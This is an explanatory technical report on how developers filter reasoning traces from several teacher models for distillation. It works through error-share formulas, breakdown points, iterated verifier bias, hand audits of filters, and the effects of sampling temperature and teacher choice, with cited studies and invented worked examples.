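# Filtering Reasoning Data from Several Teacher Models: When Selection Removes Teacher Errors and When It Concentrates Them

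## How reasoning data are made from teacher models

Reasoning distillation trains a small language model to work through problems in mathematics, programming or science by having it reproduce solutions written by a stronger model. The stronger model is called the teacher and the smaller one the student. The teacher writes solutions to thousands or even millions of problems. Each solution, called a trace, contains a written chain of reasoning and a final answer. Before training, developers usually discard some traces, most often those with wrong final answers. Any rule for choosing which traces to keep is a filter.

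The student trains on whatever data remain after filtering, including any mistakes the teachers made. Checking final answers removes many of these mistakes, but those that pass the check make up a larger share of the smaller data set.

### Training on traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model so that it assigns higher probability to the text in a set of examples. In distillation, each example holds a question *x*, the teacher's reasoning *r* and the teacher's final answer *y*. The loss is the quantity that training pushes down, and Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write it in essentially this form:

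$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,r,y)\in D} \log P_\theta(r, y \mid x)$$

Here *D* is the set of traces that survived the filter, and *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*r*, *y* | *x*) is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, assigns to the whole trace given the question. That probability is a product with one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. A token that the student gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.99 adds 0.01. Training therefore makes the student more likely to write, token by token, what the teacher wrote.

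The formula gives correct and incorrect tokens the same weight, so the student learns from a false step as much as from a sound one. The final answer gets no special weight either. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the same sum into a part for the reasoning and a part for the response that follows it, and in a long trace most of the terms belong to the reasoning. In the training set that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens, while the final answer is often a single number. A filter that checks only that number leaves nearly all of the training text unchecked.

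In this report, distillation means supervised fine-tuning of a student on a teacher's sampled traces. The word originally had a somewhat different meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the small model learned to match the large model's full set of output probabilities. Developers of reasoning models can seldom do this because, as Kajitsuka and colleagues point out, proprietary models often do not expose those probabilities, and models from different families cut text into different tokens. Developers instead sample text from the teacher and treat it like a solution written by a person.

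### Sampling temperature

A sampled trace is one draw from the many that a teacher could have written. At each position the model computes a score *z*<sub>v</sub>, called a logit, for every token *v*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. Sampling temperature, *T*, controls how far the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the formula:

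$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 the model's distribution is unchanged. Suppose a teacher is adding up the hours of a car journey and only three tokens are possible for the total.

| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1.0 | Probability at *T* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| "2" | 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| "4" | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

If 3 hours is right, the lower temperature cuts the chance of an error at this position from 33% to 18%. If the right token were "2", the lower temperature would raise the chance of an error, because it moves probability towards the top-scoring token whether or not that token is correct.

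As the temperature *T* approaches zero, the model picks the top token nearly every time, which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes as approaching greedy decoding. Repeated samples of the same question then come out almost identical, so there is little point in drawing several. In practice, developers use values well above zero. DeepSeek sampled at 1.0 in the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning (training by reward) and at 0.6 when it tested the finished model. How temperature affects the student is a separate question from how it affects the traces.

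### One question, from sampling to training

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives three teacher models the same problem and draws four traces from each. A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h, and the problem asks for its average speed over the whole trip. The trip out takes two hours and the return takes one, so the car covers 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h.

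| Teacher | Final answers | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 40, 40, 30 | The last trace adds 2 and 1 and gets 4 hours |
| B | 45, 45, 45, 40 | Three traces average the two speeds; the last does the same, then takes off 5 "because the car spends longer on the slow leg" |
| C | 40, 40, 40, 45 | One of the traces that reach 40 switches from English to Chinese halfway; the last averages the two speeds |

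The developer's answer key gives 40. Answer filtering, also called rejection sampling, keeps the seven traces that match it and drops the other five. The remaining traces include Teacher B's trace with the arbitrary subtraction and the trace that switches language. Filtering raises the share of each from one in twelve to one in seven.

Without an answer key, the developer could keep only the traces that reach the most common answer, which is called consensus filtering. Over all twelve traces, that answer is 40. If teacher B had been the only teacher, it would have been 45, and the filter would have kept three wrong traces and removed the only one that reached 40. The developer could also have another language model, called a judge, grade each trace.

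If no trace had reached 40, the answer filter would have left nothing for this question. Hard questions are the most likely to be lost this way. The developer can draw more samples, or show a teacher the correct answer and ask for a solution that reaches it. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this second method rationalization, and they left the hint out of the training example, as if the model had solved the question unaided. The resulting answer-conditioned trace may rely on the answer without deriving it. Zhang and colleagues give a plain example of this shortcut: "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36".

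In the last step, the student model is trained to reproduce each surviving trace when given the question as a prompt. Developers differ on how many traces to keep for each question. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, kept one trace for each distinct list of equations to limit near-copies. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, sampled sixteen answers per question for their largest data set.

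*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) uses a similar pipeline. The researchers tried two candidate teachers, drawing four samples per question at temperature 1.0, and kept the teacher that solved more questions. They then resampled the unsolved questions in five rounds, drawing 4 samples per question in the first round and 64 in the last, and picked one correct trace at random for each solved question. This produced traces for 1,363 of the 1,373 questions.

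### Four kinds of teacher error

The invented table contains one example of each kind of error that matters for what follows.

Teacher A's "2 + 1 = 4" is a slip, an error that varies from one sample to the next. A new trace for the same problem will probably be correct or contain an error somewhere else.

Teacher B's averaging of the two speeds is a misconception, an error the model makes repeatedly on the same kind of question. Telling a misconception from a slip takes several samples. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures for each question, the share of traces that are wrong and the number of different wrong answers among them. A teacher that rarely fails and gives different wrong answers when it does is making slips. One that often fails with nearly the same wrong answer has what the paper calls a systematic misunderstanding. Teacher B fails three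 times in four and gives the same wrong answer each time, which fits the second pattern. Teacher A's single 30 could be a slip, but it could also be a more regular error that four samples are too few to reveal. Teacher C's 45 matches teacher B's, which makes it a shared error, the same wrong answer from more than one model.

A trace that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning is a false positive. Teacher B's trace is one, since nothing in the problem justifies subtracting 5. Zelikman and colleagues print a real example from a multiple-choice question, which asks what a small dog is probably barking up after a squirrel has run home. The trace goes from "Squirrels are not small dogs" to the correct answer, a tree. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, warned that filtering by answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, especially on multiple-choice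 questions.

The fourth kind is an unwanted habit or trait that is not tied to any particular answer, like teacher C's change of language. DeepSeek found this habit in R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. When the company assembled its training set, it removed traces with mixed languages, along with those that contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. People can write such a rule only for a trait they have noticed and can describe, and checking the final answer will not find the traits they have missed.

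### How the practice developed

In the earliest of these methods, the teacher and the student were the same model. Zelikman and colleagues started with a few worked examples, had a model attempt every question in a training set, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They repeated the process with the improved model until performance levelled off. Later in 2022, Ho and colleagues used the same steps with separate teacher and student models. The teachers were versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and the students were 25 to 2,500 times smaller. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues named their version rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They drew up to 100 solutions per question at temperature 0.7, discarded those with wrong answers or arithmetic that failed a Python check, and combined the remaining solutions from several models.

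The method became much more widely known in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1 together with six distilled students of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their training set held about 800,000 samples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning traces. DeepSeek kept only correct responses, checking them by rule where it could and otherwise having an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them with a reference answer. It did not release the data, and other groups built their own. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists sets ranging from LIMO, with 817 examples, to AM, with 1.4 million. Curators commonly checked mathematics with an answer-matching program, code by running tests, and everything else with a model as judge. Nearly all of these sets took their long traces from DeepSeek-R1, so a systematic error in that model could appear in many data sets that look independent.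 Guha and colleagues also started from R1's traces, then compared three teachers and chose QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen team, for their later release.

### Why filtering became standard

Developers filter traces largely because it is convenient. Contest problems come with answers and programming exercises with tests, so a program can check a million traces without anyone reading them. Deng and colleagues list simplicity and the absence of human annotation among the method's advantages. Filtering is also useful because the fine-tuning loss treats every token alike, so a developer who wants the student to imitate only good work has to select the text beforehand.

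Zelikman and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for filtering. If each trace gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then in the formula for increasing the model's expected reward, each trace's effect on the model is proportional to its reward. Traces with wrong answers have no effect, as if they had been deleted, so the filter approximates reinforcement learning. But because the reward depends only on the answer, a false positive, which reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning, also gets a reward of 1.

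These methods assume, as Zelikman and colleagues state, that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. Guha and colleagues describe a similar intuition, that removing data that may be incorrect should help the student. The assumption is safer for some questions than for others. In long addition, a wrong step almost always makes the total wrong, so a correct total is good evidence of correct steps. But on a multiple-choice question with five options, a guess is right one time in five, whatever reasoning comes before it.

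## Measuring what a filter does to errors

In the car example, answer filtering removed every wrong answer but enlarged the share of teacher B's flawed trace. To work out such effects for any filter, a developer needs three quantities, which Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, write as *p*, φ and ψ:

- *p* is the share of traces that are wrong before filtering.
- φ (phi) is the share of right traces that the filter keeps.
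- ψ (psi) is the share of wrong traces that the filter keeps.

A perfect filter has φ = 1 and ψ = 0. A filter that throws away half the data at random has φ = ψ = 0.5.

### The share of errors after filtering

Of *N* traces, *pN* are wrong, and the filter keeps *pψN* of those. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are right, and it keeps (1 − *p*)*φN*. The share of errors among the kept traces, *e*, is therefore

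$$e = \frac{p\psi}{p\psi + (1-p)\varphi}$$

The developer has to decide what counts as a wrong trace before using the formula. If a trace is wrong when its final answer is wrong, the car example has *p* = 5/12 and ψ = 0, and the kept data are clean. If a trace is wrong when its reasoning is unsound, six of the twelve are wrong and one of those six passes the filter, so ψ = 1/6. The formula then gives *e* = 1/7, because one of the seven kept traces is teacher B's false positive.

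The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of wrong traces for each right one. Filtering multiplies the odds by ψ/φ, whatever they were before. A filter that keeps all the right traces and 10% of the wrong ones therefore reduces the odds by the same factor as one that keeps 50% of the right traces and 5% of the wrong ones, but the second filter leaves half as much data to train on.

Automatic checkers differ widely in how often they accept wrong answers and reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers, reports a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. It also reports a specialised grader, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. If a teacher is wrong 30% of the time, the language model would keep 69% of the traces, and 14.7% of those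 would be wrong. AceMath-7B-RM would keep 43%, and 1.4% of those would be wrong. AceMath-7B-RM may do less well in practice, because the wrong answers in its test were artificially corrupted, and a teacher's own mistakes could be harder to catch.

### When one kind of error grows

The same arithmetic applies to any class of traces, such as a single kind of error. Suppose the class makes up a share *s* of the data, and the filter keeps a share *k* of the class and a share *K* of all the data. The class then makes up *sk*/*K* of the filtered data. Its share grows exactly when *k* is larger than *K*.

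For all errors together, *k* is ψ, and *K* is the average of ψ and φ weighted by *p* and 1 − *p*. So the overall share of errors grows only if the filter keeps wrong traces at a higher rate than right ones, and a filter that did so would be very bad. But the share of a particular kind of error can grow even under a filter that is good on average.

A hypothetical set of 100 traces contains 70 that are sound, 20 with slips and 10 with the same misconception. The filter has no answer key. It might be a judge that catches arithmetic mistakes but rates the misconception as plausible.

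| Kind of trace | Before | Share kept | After | Share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | 90% | 63 | 86.3% |
| Slip | 20 | 5% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Misconception | 10 | 90% | 9 | 12.3% |
| All | 100 | 73% | 73 | 100% |

The filter cuts errors from 30% of the data to 13.7%, so it works well by the usual measure. But the misconception's share rises from 10% to 12.3%, because the filter keeps 90% of the examples containing the misconception and only 73% of the data overall.

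There are still seven sound traces for each misconceived one after filtering, so the misconception takes up more of the data only because the slips are gone. An error becomes more common relative to sound traces only when the filter keeps it at a rate above φ. This could happen if a judge shares the teacher's mistake and marks down traces that avoid it.

In this example ψ is 10/30, or 33%, but it depends on the teacher as well as the filter. If the teacher instead made 10 slips and 20 misconceptions, ψ would rise to 62% and the error share after filtering to 22.7%, although the filter would treat each kind of trace exactly as before. Measured values of ψ also vary across problem sets. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives results for models trained to reject faulty proofs, with a threshold set to reject at most 5% of valid ones. The models rejected 89.6% of invalid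 proofs on Putnam100, 83.2% on H2V and 62.3% on FirstProof-Eval, so ψ ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 while φ stayed at about 0.95.

### The breakdown point

Feng and colleagues proved a theorem about how many errors a very simple student can tolerate in its training data. The theorem was part of their work on model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when developers train models on the output of other models.

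In their setting, each example is a point in a space with many dimensions, and its true label is 0 or 1. The points with each label form a cloud, and the two clouds may overlap. A generator, which plays the part of the teacher, labels the points and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A filter with rates φ and ψ discards some examples, and the student, a linear classifier, learns from the rest. As the number of examples grows without limit, the student's agreement with the best possible classifier goes to 100% if *p* is below a breakdown point *p*\* and to 0% if *p* is above it, where

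$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\varphi}$$

The breakdown point *p*\* is the value of *p* at which half of the kept data are wrong. The kept data contain equal numbers of wrong and right examples when *p*ψ = (1 − *p*)φ, and solving for *p* gives the same expression, φ/(φ + ψ). The proof also uses this count, because in the symmetric case the student classifies correctly if and only if the right examples kept outnumber the wrong ones. *p*\* is 0.5 without a filter and 1 with a perfect filter.

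For the 100 traces above, *p*\* is 0.73 and *p* is 0.30, so the theorem would give the student perfect accuracy, even though about one kept trace in eight carries the misconception. That result depends on assumptions that do not hold for reasoning data:

- The student is a linear classifier with two labels and unlimited data. Feng and colleagues call the 100% figure idealised.
- Wrong labels fall on the points at random, so the correct labels on similar points can outvote them. A misconception falls on the same kind of question every time.
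- The filter treats each example independently of the others. Consensus filtering breaks this assumption, since a trace survives or not depending on what the other traces answered.

The second assumption matters most here. Suppose the misconception arises only on average-speed questions, which account for 12 of the 100 traces, 10 misconceived and 2 sound. The filter keeps both kinds at 90%, so five in six of the surviving traces on these questions are wrong. If we apply the majority condition to those questions alone, the student should fail on them, though its overall accuracy could still be high. This goes beyond what the theorem proves, but it is a reason to compute *e* separately for each type of question.

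Feng and colleagues also ran simulations with limited data, which gave less abrupt results. Training on perfectly filtered data worked as well as training on clean data. With one of the weaker filters, the student did best at around 10,000 examples and got worse with more. A plausible reason is that extra data reduce random error but not the errors that the filter lets through.

### Eigenvalues and news summaries

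Their two larger experiments tested whether *p*\* still predicts the better filter outside the theory. In one, a transformer learned from 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 symmetric matrices (five numbers that characterise each matrix). On new matrices, 20.2% of its answers were right, meaning within 1% of the truth. When the researchers let the model keep 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate the model ranked highest was right only 19.2% of the time.

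The researchers then built filters of known quality. Each kept every right answer (φ = 1) and kept wrong answers with a fixed probability ψ. They trained new models from scratch on up to 10 million filtered examples.

Without filtering, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. Between these extremes, accuracy rose with *p*\*, and the new model overtook the generator at a *p*\* of about 0.65. Feng and colleagues consider this close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but the match is loose because the generator was right 20.2% of the time, which is an error rate of about 80%. At *p*\* = 0.65, roughly two-thirds of the kept answers would still have been wrong. The new model may have been able to learn from them because an eigenvalue that is 2% off is still informative.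 Wrong answers to word problems are seldom informative in that way.

In the other experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the open language model Llama-2-7B on 12.5% of a set of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with the professional one. Because this score is a fraction, they generalised φ and ψ by counting a summary with score *s* as *s* right and 1 − *s* wrong.

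The experiment compared three ways of choosing summaries for further training with random choice. The first kept the summaries with the best true scores. The second kept those with the lowest perplexity under Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries after fine-tuning. The third kept those with the lowest perplexity under the Llama-2 model that generated them.

Choosing by true score worked best, and a model trained on 12.5% of the data, chosen this way, was better than one trained on the full set of professional summaries. Training on Llama-2's own choices gave a model better than the generator. Llama-3's choices did about as well as random ones, although Llama-3 was the stronger summariser. The measured *p*\* agreed with this ranking and was available before any training. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 was a poor selector because its scores correlated less with Llama-2's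 output, and that Llama-2 tended to pick examples that were easy to learn from.

This is good evidence that a developer should measure a selector's quality rather than infer it from the selector's general ability. It is weaker evidence about judges, because Llama-3 did not grade the texts. The selection used only the probability Llama-3 assigned to each text, and a model can assign a high probability to a wrong summary. The success of self-selection may also be partly due to new inputs, because the generator chose from articles that were not in its own training set.

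### Filtering again and again

Some developers filter more than once, as in STaR's repeated rounds of training. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed such loops in linear regression, where a model estimates unknown parameters from noisy data. Their verifier uses its own estimate of the parameters, the centre θ<sub>c</sub>, and accepts an example only if it lies close enough to what θ<sub>c</sub> predicts. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ<sub>c</sub> and the true parameters.

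In a version with a single unknown number, the true value is 0 and observations scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. A model that averages 100 real observations has a mean squared error of 0.010. It then generates a very large number of synthetic observations around its own estimate, the verifier keeps those between −1 and 1, and their average becomes the new estimate. By the formula Yi and colleagues derive, its mean squared error is about 0.0008, a twelfth of the original, because cutting off both tails pulls the estimate towards the middle of the window, which is the true value.

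If the window shifts slightly, to run from −0.8 to 1.2, the error becomes about 0.021, twice that of the unfiltered estimate. Filtering still reduces the variance, but the average of the kept observations is now near 0.14, and adding synthetic data will not correct it. In this example, shifting the window by roughly 0.14 is enough to cancel the gain from filtering. If the model had started from 400 real observations, a shift of about 0.07 would be enough. The more accurate the model already is, the less verifier bias it takes to cancel that gain.

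Repeating the process makes the bias matter more. With the shifted window, the estimate is about 0.14 after one round and 0.18 after two, and it settles at 0.20, the middle of the window. Yi and colleagues prove the general result. Let *D<sub>k</sub>* be the expected squared distance between the estimate after *k* rounds and the verifier's centre. One more round then brings it to

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\, d\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

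Here ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, *d* is the number of parameters, σ² is the variance of the noise, and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of accepted examples per direction in that round. The first term is the remaining distance from the verifier's centre, which shrinks every round. The second is noise from finite samples, which vanishes if *n<sub>k</sub>* keeps growing. The model therefore converges to the verifier's centre, even if that centre is wrong. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change where the model ends up. If the verifier rejects values that are too high but none that are too low, the estimate drifts downwards without limit.

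The experiments mostly follow this pattern:

- **Simulated regression.** With a biased verifier, the estimate moved to the verifier's centre over 60 rounds and not to the true parameters. With an unbiased verifier, filtering beat the unfiltered loop throughout.
- **Handwritten digits.** An image generator started from 500 real images, and a second network kept the 10% of its output that looked most real. After 40 rounds the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, against 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Unfiltered retraining degraded badly, and weaker verifiers led to an early plateau or a decline.
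- **News summaries.** A language model with 135 million parameters improved over the early rounds and then levelled off across 15 rounds in all, while an unfiltered copy stayed around its starting score.

In the digit experiments, the verifier selected for realistic appearance, and the images kept looking more realistic. A second measure, based on how well the model accounts for real test images, improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse. A developer who tracked only the measure closest to the verifier's criterion would have missed the decline.

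We learn less about bias from the language experiment because its filter scored summaries by comparing them with the professional ones. The theory also assumes a single set of true parameters, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge may not exist for natural language. They find a smooth change in performance where Feng and colleagues find a sudden one, and they attribute the difference to the source of the errors. In Yi and colleagues' model, errors come from the generator's own inaccurate parameters rather than from randomly flipped labels. This is closer to a teacher with misconceptions. Only the single-round result applies directly to a developer who distils once from a fixed teacher.

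### Auditing a filter by hand

To estimate φ and ψ, people have to label some traces, including some that the filter discarded. Leaving out the discarded traces biases the estimates, a problem medical researchers call verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan and 100 scans look abnormal. Of those 100 patients, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of the 75 have the disease. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of the 40 have the disease. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But 5 cases among 40 patients imply about 50 among all 400, and after scaling up both groups, the scan caught only 57% of cases. If an abnormal scan corresponds to a kept trace and disease to a correct one, the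 same mistake would make a φ of 57% look like 91%.

Audits of training data often cover only the examples a filter kept. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a proof's label only when five judgments by three models agreed. They then had people check samples from 30 slices of the kept data, each a combination of problem source, prompting method and generator model. They discarded 12 slices, and in the other 18 the models' labels matched the human labels 94.3% of the time on average. This is a sound way to measure *e*, and checking each slice separately exposed weak ones that an overall average would have hidden. The audit cannot give φ or ψ, because nobody counted the good examples among the discarded ones.

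An audit can give both rates by taking one random sample from the kept traces and another from the discarded ones. In a version of the earlier example with 10,000 traces, the filter keeps 7,300 and discards 2,700. People label 200 from each group without knowing which group a trace came from. Each label on a kept trace represents 36.5 traces, and each label on a discarded one represents 13.5.

| Kind of trace | Found in 200 kept | Found in 200 discarded | Estimated keep rate | Cautious range |
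|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 173 | 52 | 90% (φ) | 87–92% |
| Slip | 2 | 141 | 4% | 1–13% |
| Misconception | 25 | 7 | 91% | 77–97% |
| All wrong | 27 | 148 | 33% (ψ) | 24–43% |

For the misconception, the 25 labels stand for about 912 kept traces and the 7 for about 95 discarded ones, so the filter kept an estimated 912 of 1,007. The ranges come from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion *q* found in *n* labels:

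$$\frac{q+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *z* = 1.96, the Wilson score formula gives a 95% interval of 8.6% to 17.8% for 25 in 200 and 1.7% to 7.0% for 7 in 200. The limits in the last column pair the top of one interval with the bottom of the other, and they hold with about 90% confidence or better.

The filter kept 73% of all traces, and the range for the share of misconception traces it kept lies entirely above that, so the audit shows that the misconception became more common after filtering. An error's share of the data grows exactly when the error is more common among the kept traces than among the discarded ones, so no scaling is needed to tell whether it grew. Here the misconception appears in 12.5% of the kept traces and 3.5% of the discarded ones.

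A developer should also split the counts by difficulty. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks in which hidden tests decide whether a patch passes. It grouped the tasks by how many of eight attempts by a 9-billion-parameter model had passed. Of the tasks the model never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. So φ is probably lowest on the tasks that look hardest, and an average over all tasks would hide this. Wrong patches that passed were common at every level. They made up at least 26.1% of the 1,854 passing patches, and the audit could not settle another 37.3%. These figures bear on *e* rather than ψ, because they leave out the wrong patches that failed.

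Small counts are the main weakness of this method. In the scan example, 5 cases in 40 give an interval of 4% to 27%, and Cronin and Vickers show that finding one missed case instead of two would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. A good filter has the same problem, because wrong traces are rare among those it keeps. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long conversations, reports reading 119 items that an automatic audit had not flagged and finding no defects, which limits the miss rate to about 2.5%, not to zero.

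In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divide a limited number of labels between right and wrong answers. They first label a pilot sample of about ten of each, then use the judge's error rates on it to decide how many more of each to label. In one case, with a judge of φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3, about 200 labels were enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within an interval of 0.1, if the judge had scored a very large number of answers. Their correction also gives the teacher's error rate without further labelling, since *p* = (φ − *K*)/(φ − ψ).

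Each teacher needs its own labelled sample for measuring φ and ψ. Values measured on one teacher still work in the formula for *p* when another teacher is only right more or less often, but they fail when the new teacher makes different kinds of mistakes, because ψ then changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one shared set of judge error rates can bias comparisons between models.

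The labels can be wrong. Two of the researchers behind the SWE-Gym audit checked 15 patches that the audit had classed as wrong but passing, without seeing its verdicts. One agreed on 10 and the other on 12. In *RealCompanion*, the instructions for the first automatic audit contained two mistakes, and correcting them removed several hundred of the serious defects it had reported. Having two people label the same traces in a pilot round would reveal many such problems early. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), a survey, recommends that any claim about correctness be accompanied by the answer extraction method, the verifier version, the filtering rule and its known failure modes. The same record should include the label counts for kept and discarded traces, so that others can recompute the intervals.

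## Choosing teachers, temperature and number of samples

The developer's choice of teachers, temperature and number of samples per question largely determines the error share *p*, and its split between slips and misconceptions, before any filter runs. Developers use several teachers in the hope that their knowledge and weaknesses differ. They raise the temperature to get more varied solutions. They sample the same question repeatedly to get more training data and to give a teacher that fails a hard question another chance to solve it.

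### What each choice does to slips and misconceptions

If a teacher solves a question with probability *q* on each try, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A teacher that is right 70% of the time, and makes random slips the rest of the time, has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct trace in four tries. A teacher with a misconception might be right 5% of the time, so it would need 14 tries for an even chance of at least one correct trace and 64 for a 96% chance. Its rare correct traces are also more likely to be false positives, like teacher B's in the car example.

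Deng and colleagues measured how often each pattern occurs by drawing 16 traces per problem at temperature 0.7 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small mathematics model. The model almost never failed on about 40% of the problems and almost always failed on about 18%. The more often it failed on a problem, the more varied its wrong answers tended to be (a correlation of 0.55), so it did not usually fail hard problems by repeating one mistake. But on some problems it failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, and more samples from the same model would help little on these. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because a teacher that always solved the problem correctly would always be marked wrong for the same answer.

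Raising the temperature affects the two kinds of error differently. Suppose that at one point in a solution a teacher chooses between a misconceived method with a score of 2 and a sound method with a score of 0. Suppose also that the solution has 200 other points where the right token leads a wrong one by 6. The softmax formula then gives these invented figures:

| | *T* = 0.6 | *T* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
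| Chance of choosing the sound method | 3.4% | 11.9% |
| Chance of at least one slip | 0.9% | 39% |
| Chance that a trace is right throughout | 3.4% | 7.3% |
| Chance that at least one of 16 traces is right | 43% | 70% |

The higher temperature makes slips far more common, but it also helps the teacher avoid its misconception more often, and over 16 samples the second effect matters more. On a question where the teacher has no misconception, the higher temperature only does harm, cutting the share of sound traces from 99% to 61%. The extra slips mostly waste computing time if there is an answer key, but otherwise they end up in the student's training data unless another filter catches them.

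A second teacher helps to the extent that it fails on different questions from the first. In Kajitsuka et al., teachers attempted about 2,190 training questions from 15 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Qwen2.5-72B solved 1,928, Qwen2.5-14B solved 1,769, and both solved 1,684, so the smaller teacher added only 85 questions to the larger one's total. Both failed on about 175 questions, compared with about 50 if their failures had been independent. The failures overlap partly because some questions are hard for any model and both teachers come from the same family. Teachers from different developers may have fewer failures in common, but it is worth counting the overlap before adding a second teacher.

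### Temperature

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two temperatures in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*. They drew 50,000 solutions to mathematics problems from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at temperature 0.6 and another 50,000 at 1.0. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter student, on each set. They then tested both students on AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, and averaged the results over 64 attempts at each problem.

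The training loss fell quickly and smoothly on the low-temperature data but stayed higher throughout on the high-temperature data. Yan and colleagues take the higher loss as a sign that varied solutions are harder to learn. Some of the difference would appear even for a perfect student, because a student that has not memorised the samples cannot have an average loss below the entropy of the teacher's choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, a student that matched the teacher's probabilities exactly would have an average loss of 0.56 at temperature 0.6 and 0.83 at temperature 1.0.

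The student with the higher loss scored better:

| Training data from gpt-oss-120b | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at *T* = 0.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| 50,000 at *T* = 1.0 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
| 100,000 at *T* = 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| 50,000 at *T* = 0.6, then 50,000 at *T* = 1.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |

The last row shows a schedule that Yan and colleagues propose, in which the student trains first on the teacher's most typical solutions and then on the more varied ones. The schedule uses 100,000 traces, so the fair comparison is with the third row, which it beats by 2.1 and 2.4 points. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so these are small gains on a short test. None of the reported runs shuffled the two sets together or reversed their order, so the benefit could come from using both kinds of data rather than from the order.

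Results in other settings are less uniform. With 25,000 traces from a second teacher, Qwen3-Next-80B, temperature 1.0 scored higher than 0.6 on AIME 2024 (82.9 against 79.0) but lower on AIME 2025 (70.2 against 71.3). The schedule scored highest on both, at 83.1 and 73.1. Raising the temperature changed this teacher's output less than it changed gpt-oss-120b's. With a mixture of mathematics, code and science data, the higher temperature raised a programming score from 44.1 to 47.3 and left a science score at about 65.4. The schedule did no better on programming than the same amount of data generated at 1.0.

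For the final model, Yan and colleagues used about 105,000 low-temperature and 330,000 high-temperature responses. The filters they list removed overlong responses, malformed responses and repetitive text, which gpt-oss-120b produced more often at low temperatures. These filters did not check whether the answers were correct. So a student can gain from varied data even when it still contains the extra errors that come with a higher temperature.

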